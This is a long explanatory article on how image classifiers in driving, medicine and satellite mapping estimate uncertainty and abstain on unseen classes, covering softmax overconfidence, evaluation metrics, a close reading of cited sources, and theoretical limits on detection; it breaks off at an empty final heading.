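# Uncertainty estimation and unseen classes in self-driving, medical and satellite-image classifiers

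## What does it mean for a classifier to abstain on an unseen class?

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into classes. Its developers choose a list of classes in advance, such as car, pedestrian and bicycle, collect images that people have labelled with those names, and train a neural network to reproduce the labels. Self-driving cars use such networks to interpret camera images, hospitals use them on scans and tissue slides, and map-makers use them to turn satellite images into maps of forest, crops and towns. The classes on the list are called known classes. No list covers everything, so a classifier in use may be given an image of something from a class that isn't on the list, called an unseen class. A standard classifier still labels such an object as one of the known classes.

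Instead of labelling an image from an unseen class, a classifier can abstain by giving no label and leaving the case to a fallback, such as handing control to a human driver, referring a scan to a radiologist or leaving an area blank on a map. *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) calls the inability of machine learning systems to estimate their uncertainty and abstain a roadblock to their use in self-driving, medicine and satellite-image analysis. This inability comes from how a network gets from an image to a label.

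### From an image to a label

The network's last layer produces one number for each known class, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more the features of the image favour that class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that with c classes and logits z₁ to z_c, the probability of class j is

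p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_c))

The probabilities always sum to one, and the classifier picks the class with the largest.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, use the example of a classifier for cows and camels. Suppose an image of a cow produces logits of 2 for cow and 0 for camel, which softmax converts to 88% cow and 12% camel. If an image of a screwdriver produces logits of −3 and −5, weak evidence for either animal, softmax gives the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits affects the result. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "neither". The most uncertain output this classifier can produce is 50% each, which a badly blurred cow might also get. In practice, networks often assign unfamiliar objects to a known class with high confidence.

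Longer lists of classes work the same way. *Dynamic World, Near real-time global 10 m land use land cover mapping* (Brown, Brumby and colleagues, 2022) describes a global land-cover map in which a network gives every 10-metre pixel a probability for each of nine classes: water, trees, grass, flooded vegetation, crops, shrub and scrub, built area, bare ground, and snow and ice. Cloud isn't among the nine, so a separate procedure finds the cloudy pixels and masks them out. Without the mask, the network would have to label a cloud as one of the nine classes, quite possibly snow.

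### Ambiguous, changed or unseen

Images can be hard to classify for different reasons, and only some of them call for abstaining.

An image may belong to one of the known classes, but it may be unclear which one. Brown and colleagues' annotators had more trouble with shrub and flooded vegetation than with water or crops, because those areas mix several kinds of plant and vary in appearance. On the road, some vehicles could be classed as either cars or vans. In a pathology lab, two experts might disagree about a patch of tissue at the edge of a tumour.

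In other cases, the class is known but the conditions have changed, which researchers call covariate shift. A street in a snowstorm still contains cars and pedestrians, and a tumour on a slide from a new hospital is still a tumour, though the slide may look different. The drop in accuracy can be large. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) report in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying such changes, that a land-use classifier was right on 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, even though its training images covered both regions.

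When an input belongs to an unseen class, which papers call semantic shift, every label available to the classifier is wrong. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tests this case for driving. Most networks that label street scenes pixel by pixel learn the 19 classes of the Cityscapes dataset, so the researchers gathered 100 street images containing animals, odd vehicles and other things outside those classes. In medicine, the equivalent is a disease that the developers left off the list. In satellite imagery, it would be a field of sunflowers given to a crop-mapping system that has learned only wheat, maize and soy.

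Papers use the term "out-of-distribution" for both changed conditions and unseen classes, although the ideal response to each is different. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) hold that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. In the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) agree for most tasks but make an exception for high-risk ones such as medical image classification, where they think a system may rightly reject anything that differs from its training data. If a hospital's classifier abstains on every slide from a new scanner, it avoids errors on those slides, but the hospital can't use it to classify them.

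It can be unclear which objects the list of classes covers. Chan and colleagues don't count a car in a novel colour as an anomaly, but they found no clear way to separate cars, vans and rickshaws. Partly for that reason, they added a second test, which checks only whether something is on the drivable road, whatever its class. This test is arguably more relevant to deciding whether a car should brake.

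### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually sort these difficulties under two headings. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice-playing) is noise in the labels themselves: given this image, how far does the right label remain open? Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge: how unlike the training images is this one? Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz write the distinction as a factorisation of the probability of seeing image x with label y:

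p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p(x)

The factor p(y | x) represents aleatoric uncertainty, and p(x) represents epistemic uncertainty. A blurry animal that could be a cow or a camel should raise aleatoric uncertainty, and a screwdriver should raise epistemic uncertainty. Changed conditions, such as snow covering a street, should also raise epistemic uncertainty because they make the input atypical. So even a perfect measure of atypicality could not distinguish an unseen class from a familiar one in bad weather.

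The usual rule that more training data shrinks epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty is a rough guide at best. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, points out that aleatoric uncertainty can be reduced by measuring something extra about each input. For instance, an additional infrared band might separate two crops that look identical in visible light. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions. In their example of a learner that has narrowed its options to two opposite hypotheses, one school puts epistemic uncertainty at the maximum because the hypotheses disagree completely, while another puts it near zero because only two remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

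Many methods estimate epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much plausible versions of the classifier disagree about a label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this measures doubt about which known label applies, when the issue is whether any of them does. With unlimited images of cats and dogs, the plausible versions of a cat-dog classifier would converge and their disagreement would fall to zero, even though the classifier had never been trained on an airplane. When the researchers trained a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks on growing amounts of data, it got worse at flagging other classes.

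This objection is weaker against definitions based on p(x), which depend directly on how closely an image resembles the training images. But collecting enough data doesn't always remove epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty remains after any amount of the kind of data the system encounters in use, yet disappears after a single observation obtained in a different way.

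### The reject-or-classify rule

The standard recipe for abstaining goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970. It needs an uncertainty score u(x), a number computed for each image x and meant to be high when the classifier should not be trusted. Developers then proceed like this:

1. Train the classifier on images of the known classes, holding some back.
2. Compute u(x) for every held-back image.
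3. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. With 1,000 held-back images, 50 score above it.
4. In use, abstain on any image that scores above the threshold, and give every other image its most probable known class.

The recipe is convenient because it doesn't require images of unseen classes. But without them, it can only fix the share of known-class images on which the system abstains, at about 5%. The share of unseen-class images the system catches depends entirely on how well u separates them from known-class images. The 5% also holds only as long as the known classes look the way they did in the held-back images, and the first week of snow could push it much higher. The 95 is a convention, and a developer who weighs the harm of a needless stop against that of a collision may choose another number.

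Each image then ends in one of four ways:

| | Classifier gives a label | Classifier abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Image of a known class** | Accepted, though the label may be the wrong known class | False alarm |
| **Image of an unseen class** | Miss | Caught |

The false-alarm cell is a little unfair because it includes abstentions that did no harm, such as one on a blurry cow that the classifier would have called a camel. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat abstaining on hard images of known classes as a separate problem, selective classification. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz's test still counts every abstention on a known class as an error.

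Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz criticise the rule because it uses only u, so an inaccurate score can lead to the rejection of an image that would have been easy to classify, and because the decision is all or nothing. They propose adding an entry to the softmax output, so that (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) would mean 10% cow, 0% camel and 90% neither. They fit that entry without any images of unseen classes by relabelling the most uncertain 5% of held-back images as "neither" and training on those.

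One way to handle unseen classes is to add a class called "anything else" and fill it with pictures of other things. Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The method works when developers can guess what the unseen classes will look like, which they mostly can't do for a public road.

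### Calibration, AUROC and FPR95

Calibration is agreement between a classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that labels ten images, each with a confidence of 0.7. The classifier is calibrated at that level if seven labels are right, and overconfident if only four are. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that networks of the time were poorly calibrated and that a simple remedy, dividing all the logits by one fitted number called a temperature, worked surprisingly well. Some later designs are better calibrated to begin with. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which vision transformers, a newer type of network, were both accurate and well calibrated.

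Researchers usually measure calibration on known classes only. A classifier trained on cows and camels can be perfectly calibrated on those two classes and still label a screwdriver a cow with 95% confidence. The test set contains no screwdrivers, so the calibration measurement misses this error. Dividing the logits by a temperature still leaves the probabilities of cow and camel adding up to 100%.

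AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score separates unseen classes from known ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen image of an unseen class has a higher score than a randomly chosen image of a known class, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Li and colleagues used AUROC to show how poorly uncertainty scores can distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. They compared images of unseen classes with images from the ImageNet dataset that show objects from several of its 1,000 classes. Scores computed from the logits reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

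AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working system needs a single one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the error rate on the "negative" group when the threshold is set to get 95% of the "positive" group right. However, researchers disagree about which group is positive.

In image classification, the positives are usually the known classes, so FPR95 is the share of unseen-class images that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of known-class images, as *In or Out?* (2023) defines it. In road-anomaly work, the positives are the anomalous pixels, both for Chan and colleagues and in *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (2021), so FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the system flags when it flags 95% of the anomalous ones.

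The two conventions can give very different values of FPR95. Suppose there are 100 known-class images and 100 unseen-class images. 90 of the unseen images score above every known image, and the other 10 score below every known image. AUROC is 0.9 whichever group is positive. Accepting 95% of the known images also accepts the 10 low-scoring unseen ones, so FPR95 is 10% by the image-classification convention. Catching 95% of the unseen images requires lowering the threshold until the system flags every known image too, so FPR95 is 100% by the road convention.

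The meaning of a published FPR95 figure also depends on whether the paper treats known or unseen classes as positive. Li and colleagues report an average FPR95 above 60% for logit-based scores on ImageNet, meaning that the classifiers accepted most of the unseen-class images. Chan and colleagues report 72% on their road anomalies for a score based on the largest softmax probability, meaning that finding nearly all of the anomalous area required flagging 72% of the normal pixels. The field of study doesn't reliably indicate which definition a paper uses. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is also for image classification but treats unseen classes as positive, and Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without noting the change.

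## Who called this a roadblock, and what did their sources show?

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz worked at Facebook's AI research laboratory in Paris, and their 2021 paper was mainly a benchmark for uncertainty scores. Its second paragraph makes the roadblock claim about "critical applications" in general, and the next sentence lists self-driving, medicine and satellite imagery, with one citation for each. Neither sentence mentions a delayed or withdrawn product, so any evidence has to come from the cited works. The citations follow the names of the fields, and the two researchers may have meant them only as examples of work on uncertainty in each.

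The claim is about unseen classes. The paper's formal setup assumes that unfamiliar inputs belong to different classes from the training images, which excludes changed conditions such as snow or new scanners. Direct support would therefore be a case where a classifier failed to abstain on an input from an unseen class, in a setting where the error mattered.

### A steering network in a simulator

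The self-driving citation is to *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018), by Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal at the University of Oxford. They studied networks that turn the pixels from a car's front camera directly into a steering angle, with no separate step for recognising cars or pedestrians. They collected 24,496 images from Udacity's driving simulator, with the car moving at around 15 mph, and kept a random fifth for testing.

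The researchers trained two networks. One predicted the steering angle as a number, and the other classified it into one of 200 classes, each a quarter of a degree wide, covering the simulator's range from 25 degrees left to 25 degrees right. The classifier picked the right class 67% of the time, and when it was wrong, it was often off by only a few classes. It averaged between zero and one crash per lap.

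Michelmore and colleagues measured uncertainty using dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends, but the researchers left it on and ran each frame through the network 128 times, so that every pass used a slightly different network. If the passes disagree, the steering angle depends on which units happened to be active, which is a reason not to trust it.

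The most promising of their scores was mutual information. With T passes, where p_t is the list of class probabilities from pass t and p̄ is the average of those lists, the formula is

I = H(p̄) − (H(p_1) + … + H(p_T)) / T

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. It equals the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed.

Suppose the only two classes are left and right. If half the passes put all the probability on left and half put it all on right, the average is 50% each, which has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Each pass has an entropy of zero, so mutual information is 0.69. If every pass instead gives 50% each, both entropies are 0.69 and mutual information is zero. The score is high when the passes disagree and low when they agree, even if they agree on 50% each.

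In one test, the researchers drew the predicted angle on 200 randomly chosen test images as a straight line covering about three seconds of travel. They labelled the angle safe if a car following the line would still be on the road. Mutual information separated unsafe angles from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.77. The variance between passes, used with the network that predicted a number, had an AUROC of only 0.64, but this comparison changes both the network and the score. At the threshold they chose, mutual information flagged 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones.

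They also let the network drive until it crashed, then looked back at the scores. In the five crashes they tabulate, mutual information peaked about one to five seconds before the crash. Three seconds before a crash, a threshold of 0.501 caught 73% of cases, with false alarms in 28% of normal driving. They chose the thresholds using the same data they used to calculate these rates, so results on new data would probably be somewhat worse.

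A false-alarm rate of 28% is too high for a car on the road. The simulator supplied about six frames a second, so if the rate held for every frame, uneventful driving would trigger one to two false alarms per second on average. Michelmore and colleagues called the results preliminary and planned to test other speeds.

None of this involved an unseen class. The classes were 200 steering angles covering every angle the simulator allows, so every image's correct angle was among them. The images could still have been unfamiliar, as in the paper's example of a network trained only on highways that then receives an image of a dirt track. But the researchers didn't run that test, and their 200 labelled images came from the same pool as the training images. The frames just before a crash may have been more unusual, since careful driving rarely points the camera at the verge. The car also didn't change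 its behaviour when the score was high, so the experiment tested the score as a warning signal but didn't test abstaining.

The score may not work as well on unseen classes. When Belghazi and Lopez-Paz tried the same formula on them with ten dropout passes, its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. That fits Li and colleagues' objection to scores based on disagreement.

A follow-up from the Oxford group would have been a better citation, because it gave the car a fallback. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, used CARLA, a more realistic simulator. For each image, they sampled many versions of the network and measured what share of them steered close to the chosen angle:

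- Below 70% agreement, the car slowed down and alerted the operator.
- Below 60%, it braked and told the operator to take over.
- If agreement was at least 70% but mutual information was above 0.45, it slowed down.

The researchers put a stationary vehicle in the road ahead. In what they call unknown conditions, the rule raised the estimated probability of a safe run from 0.00 to 0.90 (±0.05). In the conditions used for training, the car stayed safe and never needed the operator. The experiment does test abstaining, but the training data already included stationary vehicles, so the obstacle wasn't from an unseen class.

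In another experiment in the same paper, a dropout network trained only in clear weather at midday drove through a roundabout perfectly under those conditions. Its estimated safety was 0.87 across several kinds of weather, and fell to 0.58 when rain was included. The experiment didn't use the stopping rule, so it doesn't show whether the uncertainty score would have detected the problem.

More recent results are better. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, also used the Udacity simulator, with more than 70 simulations and over 250 failures. They set their thresholds using only normal driving, much like the reject-or-classify rule. They compared dropout with ensembles, in which several separately trained copies of a network each predict an angle and the spread of the predictions is the uncertainty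 score. Both methods predicted most failures several seconds ahead, and ensembles did so without any false alarms. The failures came from snow, darkness and faults deliberately introduced into the networks. The case for uncertainty scores in simulated driving is therefore much stronger than in 2018, but these experiments don't cover unseen classes.

### Medicine and the nuclear stockpile

The medical citation is *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making* (2019), a four-page perspective by Edmon Begoli, Tanmoy Bhattacharya and Dimitri Kusnezov. Begoli and Bhattacharya worked at two US national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and Kusnezov worked at the US Department of Energy. They argue that medicine has inspired AI researchers from the start but has been slow to adopt their systems, mainly because people are reluctant to let a machine make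 decisions when patients' safety is at stake. To overcome this, they want medical AI to develop a formal discipline of uncertainty quantification, with methods for establishing how far to trust a model's results. They would base it on the discipline that supports nuclear stockpile stewardship.

Supercomputer simulations of nuclear processes have replaced physical tests in stockpile stewardship, so scientists need to know how closely the simulations match reality. In an interview with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Begoli also gave the example of hurricane forecasts, which emergency planners can act on because they come with a degree of confidence. Asked how far medical AI lagged behind such fields, Begoli answered "very far behind".

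The perspective acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. A nuclear simulation rests on well-understood physics, so scientists can draw some conclusions about conditions nobody has observed. Begoli pointed out that physicists knew the general structure of the atom before anyone could see one. A diagnostic network learns from examples, and there is no comparable theory of how it should behave. Begoli called "the absence of theory" the most challenging part of applying uncertainty quantification to medical AI.

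That absence is especially a problem for unseen classes. Nothing in a network's training on ten skin conditions determines what it should output for an eleventh, whereas the laws of physics still hold at a temperature that nobody has tested.

Begoli's definition of uncertainty quantification also covers more than abstaining. It includes measuring a system's overall performance and its sensitivity to particular datasets, and Begoli likened it to physicians' exams and years of training. A hospital could use such checks to decide whether to adopt a classifier, but they wouldn't reveal that a particular patient has a disease missing from the classifier's list. Begoli also hoped for networks built to quantify their own errors, which is closer to an uncertainty score.

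In their perspective, Begoli and colleagues argue for a research programme and report no experiment on abstaining. They cite work on open-set classification, which deals with inputs that belong to none of the known classes, so they knew about the problem. They also had an institutional interest in the programme. Begoli said in the interview that a secondary goal of the paper was to suggest that the Department of Energy and its laboratories should play leading roles.

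Of the three cited works, this one comes closest to the roadblock claim, because it states that a lack of trust has held back adoption. That is plausible, but distrust has many possible causes. A physician who has seen a system misread ordinary pneumonia has enough reason to distrust it, regardless of how it handles diseases absent from its training data.

### Soil maps of France

For satellite imagery, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz cite Wadoux (2019), *Using deep learning for multivariate mapping of soil with quantified uncertainty*. Wadoux trained a single network to predict six soil properties across metropolitan France, covering texture, organic carbon, pH and nitrogen. The measurements came from LUCAS, a European land survey that includes topsoil samples. The inputs were map layers describing the environmental factors that form soil, and the network benefited from using the layers within 4.5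 km of each site. The task was not to classify satellite images, although map layers of this kind often come partly from satellites.

The network predicts a number for each property, such as a pH of 6.3, so this is regression and the uncertainty is a range around the number. Wadoux estimated that range with a two-step method based on bootstrapping, which means retraining the network on random resamples of the data and recording how much its predictions vary.

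One of the checks on these estimates used the standardised squared prediction error:

θ = (measured value − predicted value)² / predicted variance

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the predicted variances are right, the median θ should be about 0.455. A higher median means the errors are larger than the stated uncertainty implies. The paper also used accuracy plots, which show, for example, whether the 90% ranges contain about 90% of the measured values. Wadoux concluded that the method quantified the uncertainty accurately but slightly underestimated it, so the ranges were a little too narrow.

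This is the regression counterpart of good calibration, and it has the same limitation. All the training and test measurements came from France, so the results don't show whether the ranges would widen for, say, tropical soil. There were also no unseen classes, since every soil has a pH. A map-maker could leave a place blank where the range is too wide to be useful, but the checks covered only the accuracy of the ranges, not the effect of leaving places blank.

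If anything, the paper is evidence against part of the roadblock sentence. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz wrote that machine learning systems are unable to estimate their uncertainty, but this paper, which they cited, concludes that a neural network can do so accurately, at least for soil in one country.

### What the citations support

The three works make a reasonable case that people who use neural networks to steer cars, diagnose patients or map soil need to know how uncertain the outputs are. But none of them tested whether a classifier abstains when given an input from an unseen class.

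The sources also contain little evidence that the problem was keeping systems out of use. Michelmore and colleagues note at the start that developers were already putting neural networks into autonomous cars, which had driven millions of miles without human intervention. Their example of a failure is a fatal crash in 2016, when Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from a bright sky. Trucks are common on roads, so this looks more like a case of difficult conditions than of an unseen class.

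The roadblock claim could still be right, but it needs other evidence. Researchers can test whether classifiers abstain on unseen classes by withholding some classes from training, as Belghazi and Lopez-Paz did in their benchmark. They would need accident reports, regulators' decisions and records of what companies have deployed to show whether a failure to abstain keeps classifiers out of cars, hospitals and mapping projects.

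## Why are classifiers confident about classes they have never seen?

Suppose a car's camera picks up a horse, and a classifier trained only on pedestrians, bicycles and cars produces logits of 4, 1 and 0. The softmax probability of "pedestrian" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or 94%.

As with the cow and the screwdriver, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits. Doubling the logits from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 doubles the gaps and raises the top probability to 99.7%, so a network that produces larger logits looks more certain even if it has learned nothing more about horses.

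Temperature scaling, the usual remedy for overconfidence, divides the logits of every image by the same number. Dividing by 2 lowers the horse image's top probability to 74%, dividing by 4 lowers it to 54%, and a very large temperature brings it close to 33%, an even split between the three classes. But a real pedestrian with the same logits of 4, 1 and 0 also drops to 74%, and the two images remain tied at any temperature. Developers choose the temperature using images of known classes, so it contains no information about horses.

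### Confidence far from the training data

For one common type of network, confidence can grow without any evidence at all. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is just a linear formula. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logit for class k is

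f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

where v_k is a list of weights, one per pixel value, and a_k is a constant. Now take an input x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The theorem is that for almost any x, the confidence in some class tends to 100%. The proof has three steps:

1. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so the line from x outwards eventually enters one and stays there.
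2. In that last region, the logit for class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
3. The softmax probability of the leading class is 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes). As the leads grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the probability tends to one.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues expect of practically any normally trained network. "Almost any x" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly. Dividing the logits by a temperature only delays the result, because the top class's lead still keeps growing. Abstaining when confidence is low doesn't help either, because confidence on these inputs is high.

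The theorem also assumes that pixel values can grow without limit, but real images have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested what happens within the limits. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 8.1. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

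Unseen classes are a different case because their images aren't made by multiplying the pixel values of other images. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on test images of its own classes, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of object. Confidence was lower on unseen classes, but the AUROC was only about 0.85 for both unseen datasets.

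Hein and colleagues then trained a network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes when given noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Average confidence fell from 83% to 10% on ordinary noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 76%. High confidence far from the training data can therefore largely be fixed, but this training did not lower confidence on ordinary photographs of unseen objects.

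### What training leaves out

The logits are weighted sums of features, which are numbers that the network's second-to-last layer computes from the image. Training adjusts these features to separate the known classes, so they can leave out information that doesn't help with this, even if that information would make a new class obvious.

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Presumably fur alone is enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network didn't need to learn what makes a cat different from a dog. When they showed it images of dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. A score based on how far an image's features lie from those of the training images had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A score based on the logits has the same problem, since the logits are computed from the same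 features.

Larger networks trained on more classes lose less of the information that separates known from unseen classes. Li and colleagues measured this loss by training a linear classifier on a network's features, using examples of both known and unseen images. A real system wouldn't have examples of the unseen classes, so this should be close to a best case. Even with features from the network with the most training, a large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the error (one minus AUROC) was more than 5% on a difficult set of unseen classes. The researchers call this error irreducible, which is a little strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

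Scores in actual use did considerably worse than this best case, often because they gave weight to features that didn't help distinguish known from unseen images. Using only the most relevant combinations of features raised the AUROC of a distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed images of the unseen classes to find those combinations, and for one network, the best combinations for one set of unseen images made detection worse on two others.

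### Missing familiarity

Scores computed from logits still catch many unseen classes. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that these scores detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network trained on cats might have features that respond to whiskers and fur, each of which adds to the cat logit. A teapot activates few of these features, so its cat logit is low, and its logits for the other classes are low for the same reason. The scores can therefore flag the teapot even if the network has no feature for spouts.

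If that is right, the largest logit should be a better score than the largest probability. The horse has logits of 4, 1 and 0. An image of a person riding a bicycle, with logits of 8, 7 and 0, has many familiar features, but they support two classes, so softmax gives the top class only 73%. The horse therefore looks more familiar than the cyclist by largest probability, but less familiar by largest logit (4 against 8). Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, also found that the largest logit worked better, and Dietterich and Guyer developed their hypothesis partly to explain that paper's results.

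In a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images of the other four classes activated about six. To check whether the missing features belonged to the objects or to their backgrounds, Dietterich and Guyer trained another network on eight classes, blurred the object in each photograph and recorded which features changed. They then tested images from seven unseen classes. In the image that scored as most novel, features that normally respond to the object accounted for 6.2 points of the drop in the largest logit. Features that count against the class, and are normally less active when the object is present, accounted for another 1.1, and the other features affected by blurring for about 0.2. But some unseen objects activated the familiar features more strongly than a typical known object does, so a system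 would fail to detect that they were new.

Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions:

- The largest logit should beat a distance score that treats all features as relevant. It did, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.60 on CIFAR-10. This is weak support for the hypothesis, since Li and colleagues' point about irrelevant features predicts the same thing.
- Hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54.
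- Training on extra classes should help, because it produces more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a network with ten known classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score used only the original ten logits.

The hypothesis also implies two kinds of failure. A pedestrian half hidden behind a van could cause a false alarm, and an unseen object next to a familiar one could go unnoticed because the familiar object keeps the largest logit high. Most street scenes contain at least one familiar object, such as a car. Dietterich and Guyer suggest first finding the separate objects in an image and then scoring each on its own, but this works only if the first step finds objects of unseen classes.

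### Modelling the images themselves

If classifiers discard too much information, an alternative is to train a second model on the images without their labels. This model estimates the density p(x), roughly how typical an image x is of the training data, and the system abstains when the density is low. The proposal dates back to at least 1994.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a density model can rate unfamiliar images as far likelier than images of the kind it was trained on. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a likelier image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46, while photographs of house numbers, which the model had never been trained on, averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.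 The model therefore assigned a typical house-number photograph a density around 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with one trained on celebrities' faces and tested on house numbers. Two other types of density model had the problem too, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

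Nalisnick and colleagues traced the failure to simple statistics. House-number images have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all. A bell curve is also densest at its centre, even though in thousands of dimensions hardly any real samples fall near there. They derived this explanation mathematically only for a restricted version of Glow, using an approximation. They note that density models can detect unfamiliar images with other scores or different training, so their result is a stronger argument against using raw likelihood than against density models in general.

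Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model does not measure whether an input comes from an unseen class. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with known ones drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and unseen ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging the largest numbers instead gives 0.92. The best score depends on the ratio p(x | unseen) / p(x), and a model of the known inputs gives only the denominator. Guessing the numerator is risky. If the unseen inputs were centred on −2, flagging the largest numbers would have an AUROC of 0.08.

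### When can detection be learned at all?

Fang, Li and colleagues derived formal limits from this dependence on the unseen classes in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended them in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They consider a family of situations, each with one distribution of known-class images and another of unseen-class images. Detection is learnable for the family if a single algorithm, trained on n known-class examples, comes within a margin ε(n) of the lowest achievable error in every situation, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

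Ordinary classification can meet this kind of standard without assumptions about the distributions, but Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unseen classes can't. If images from known and unseen classes can overlap, no detection algorithm succeeds in every situation. Intuitively, this is because the training images are the same whichever unseen classes appear later. When an image could belong to either group, the right decision depends on how common the unseen class is, which can't be learned from images of known classes, however many there are.

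Even without overlap, fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it helps little with a real training set. Fang and colleagues do find, however, that detection is learnable in some realistic cases, such as when unseen images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

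Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of these negative results become positive under a looser definition of learnable. Uniform learnability requires one sample size to be enough for every case, while the looser non-uniform learnability lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Garov and Chaudhuri also observe that detection works reasonably well in practice, which the negative results don't explain.

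Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a related limit on improving an existing score. If a new score reverses the order of even two images, it does worse than the old one for some choice of known and unseen data. Their proof makes one of the two images the only known input and the other the only unseen one. That is far from any real application, so the theorem rules out a guaranteed improvement everywhere but is of little use for predicting whether a change will help in a particular hospital.

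### The wrong question, or a good enough answer?

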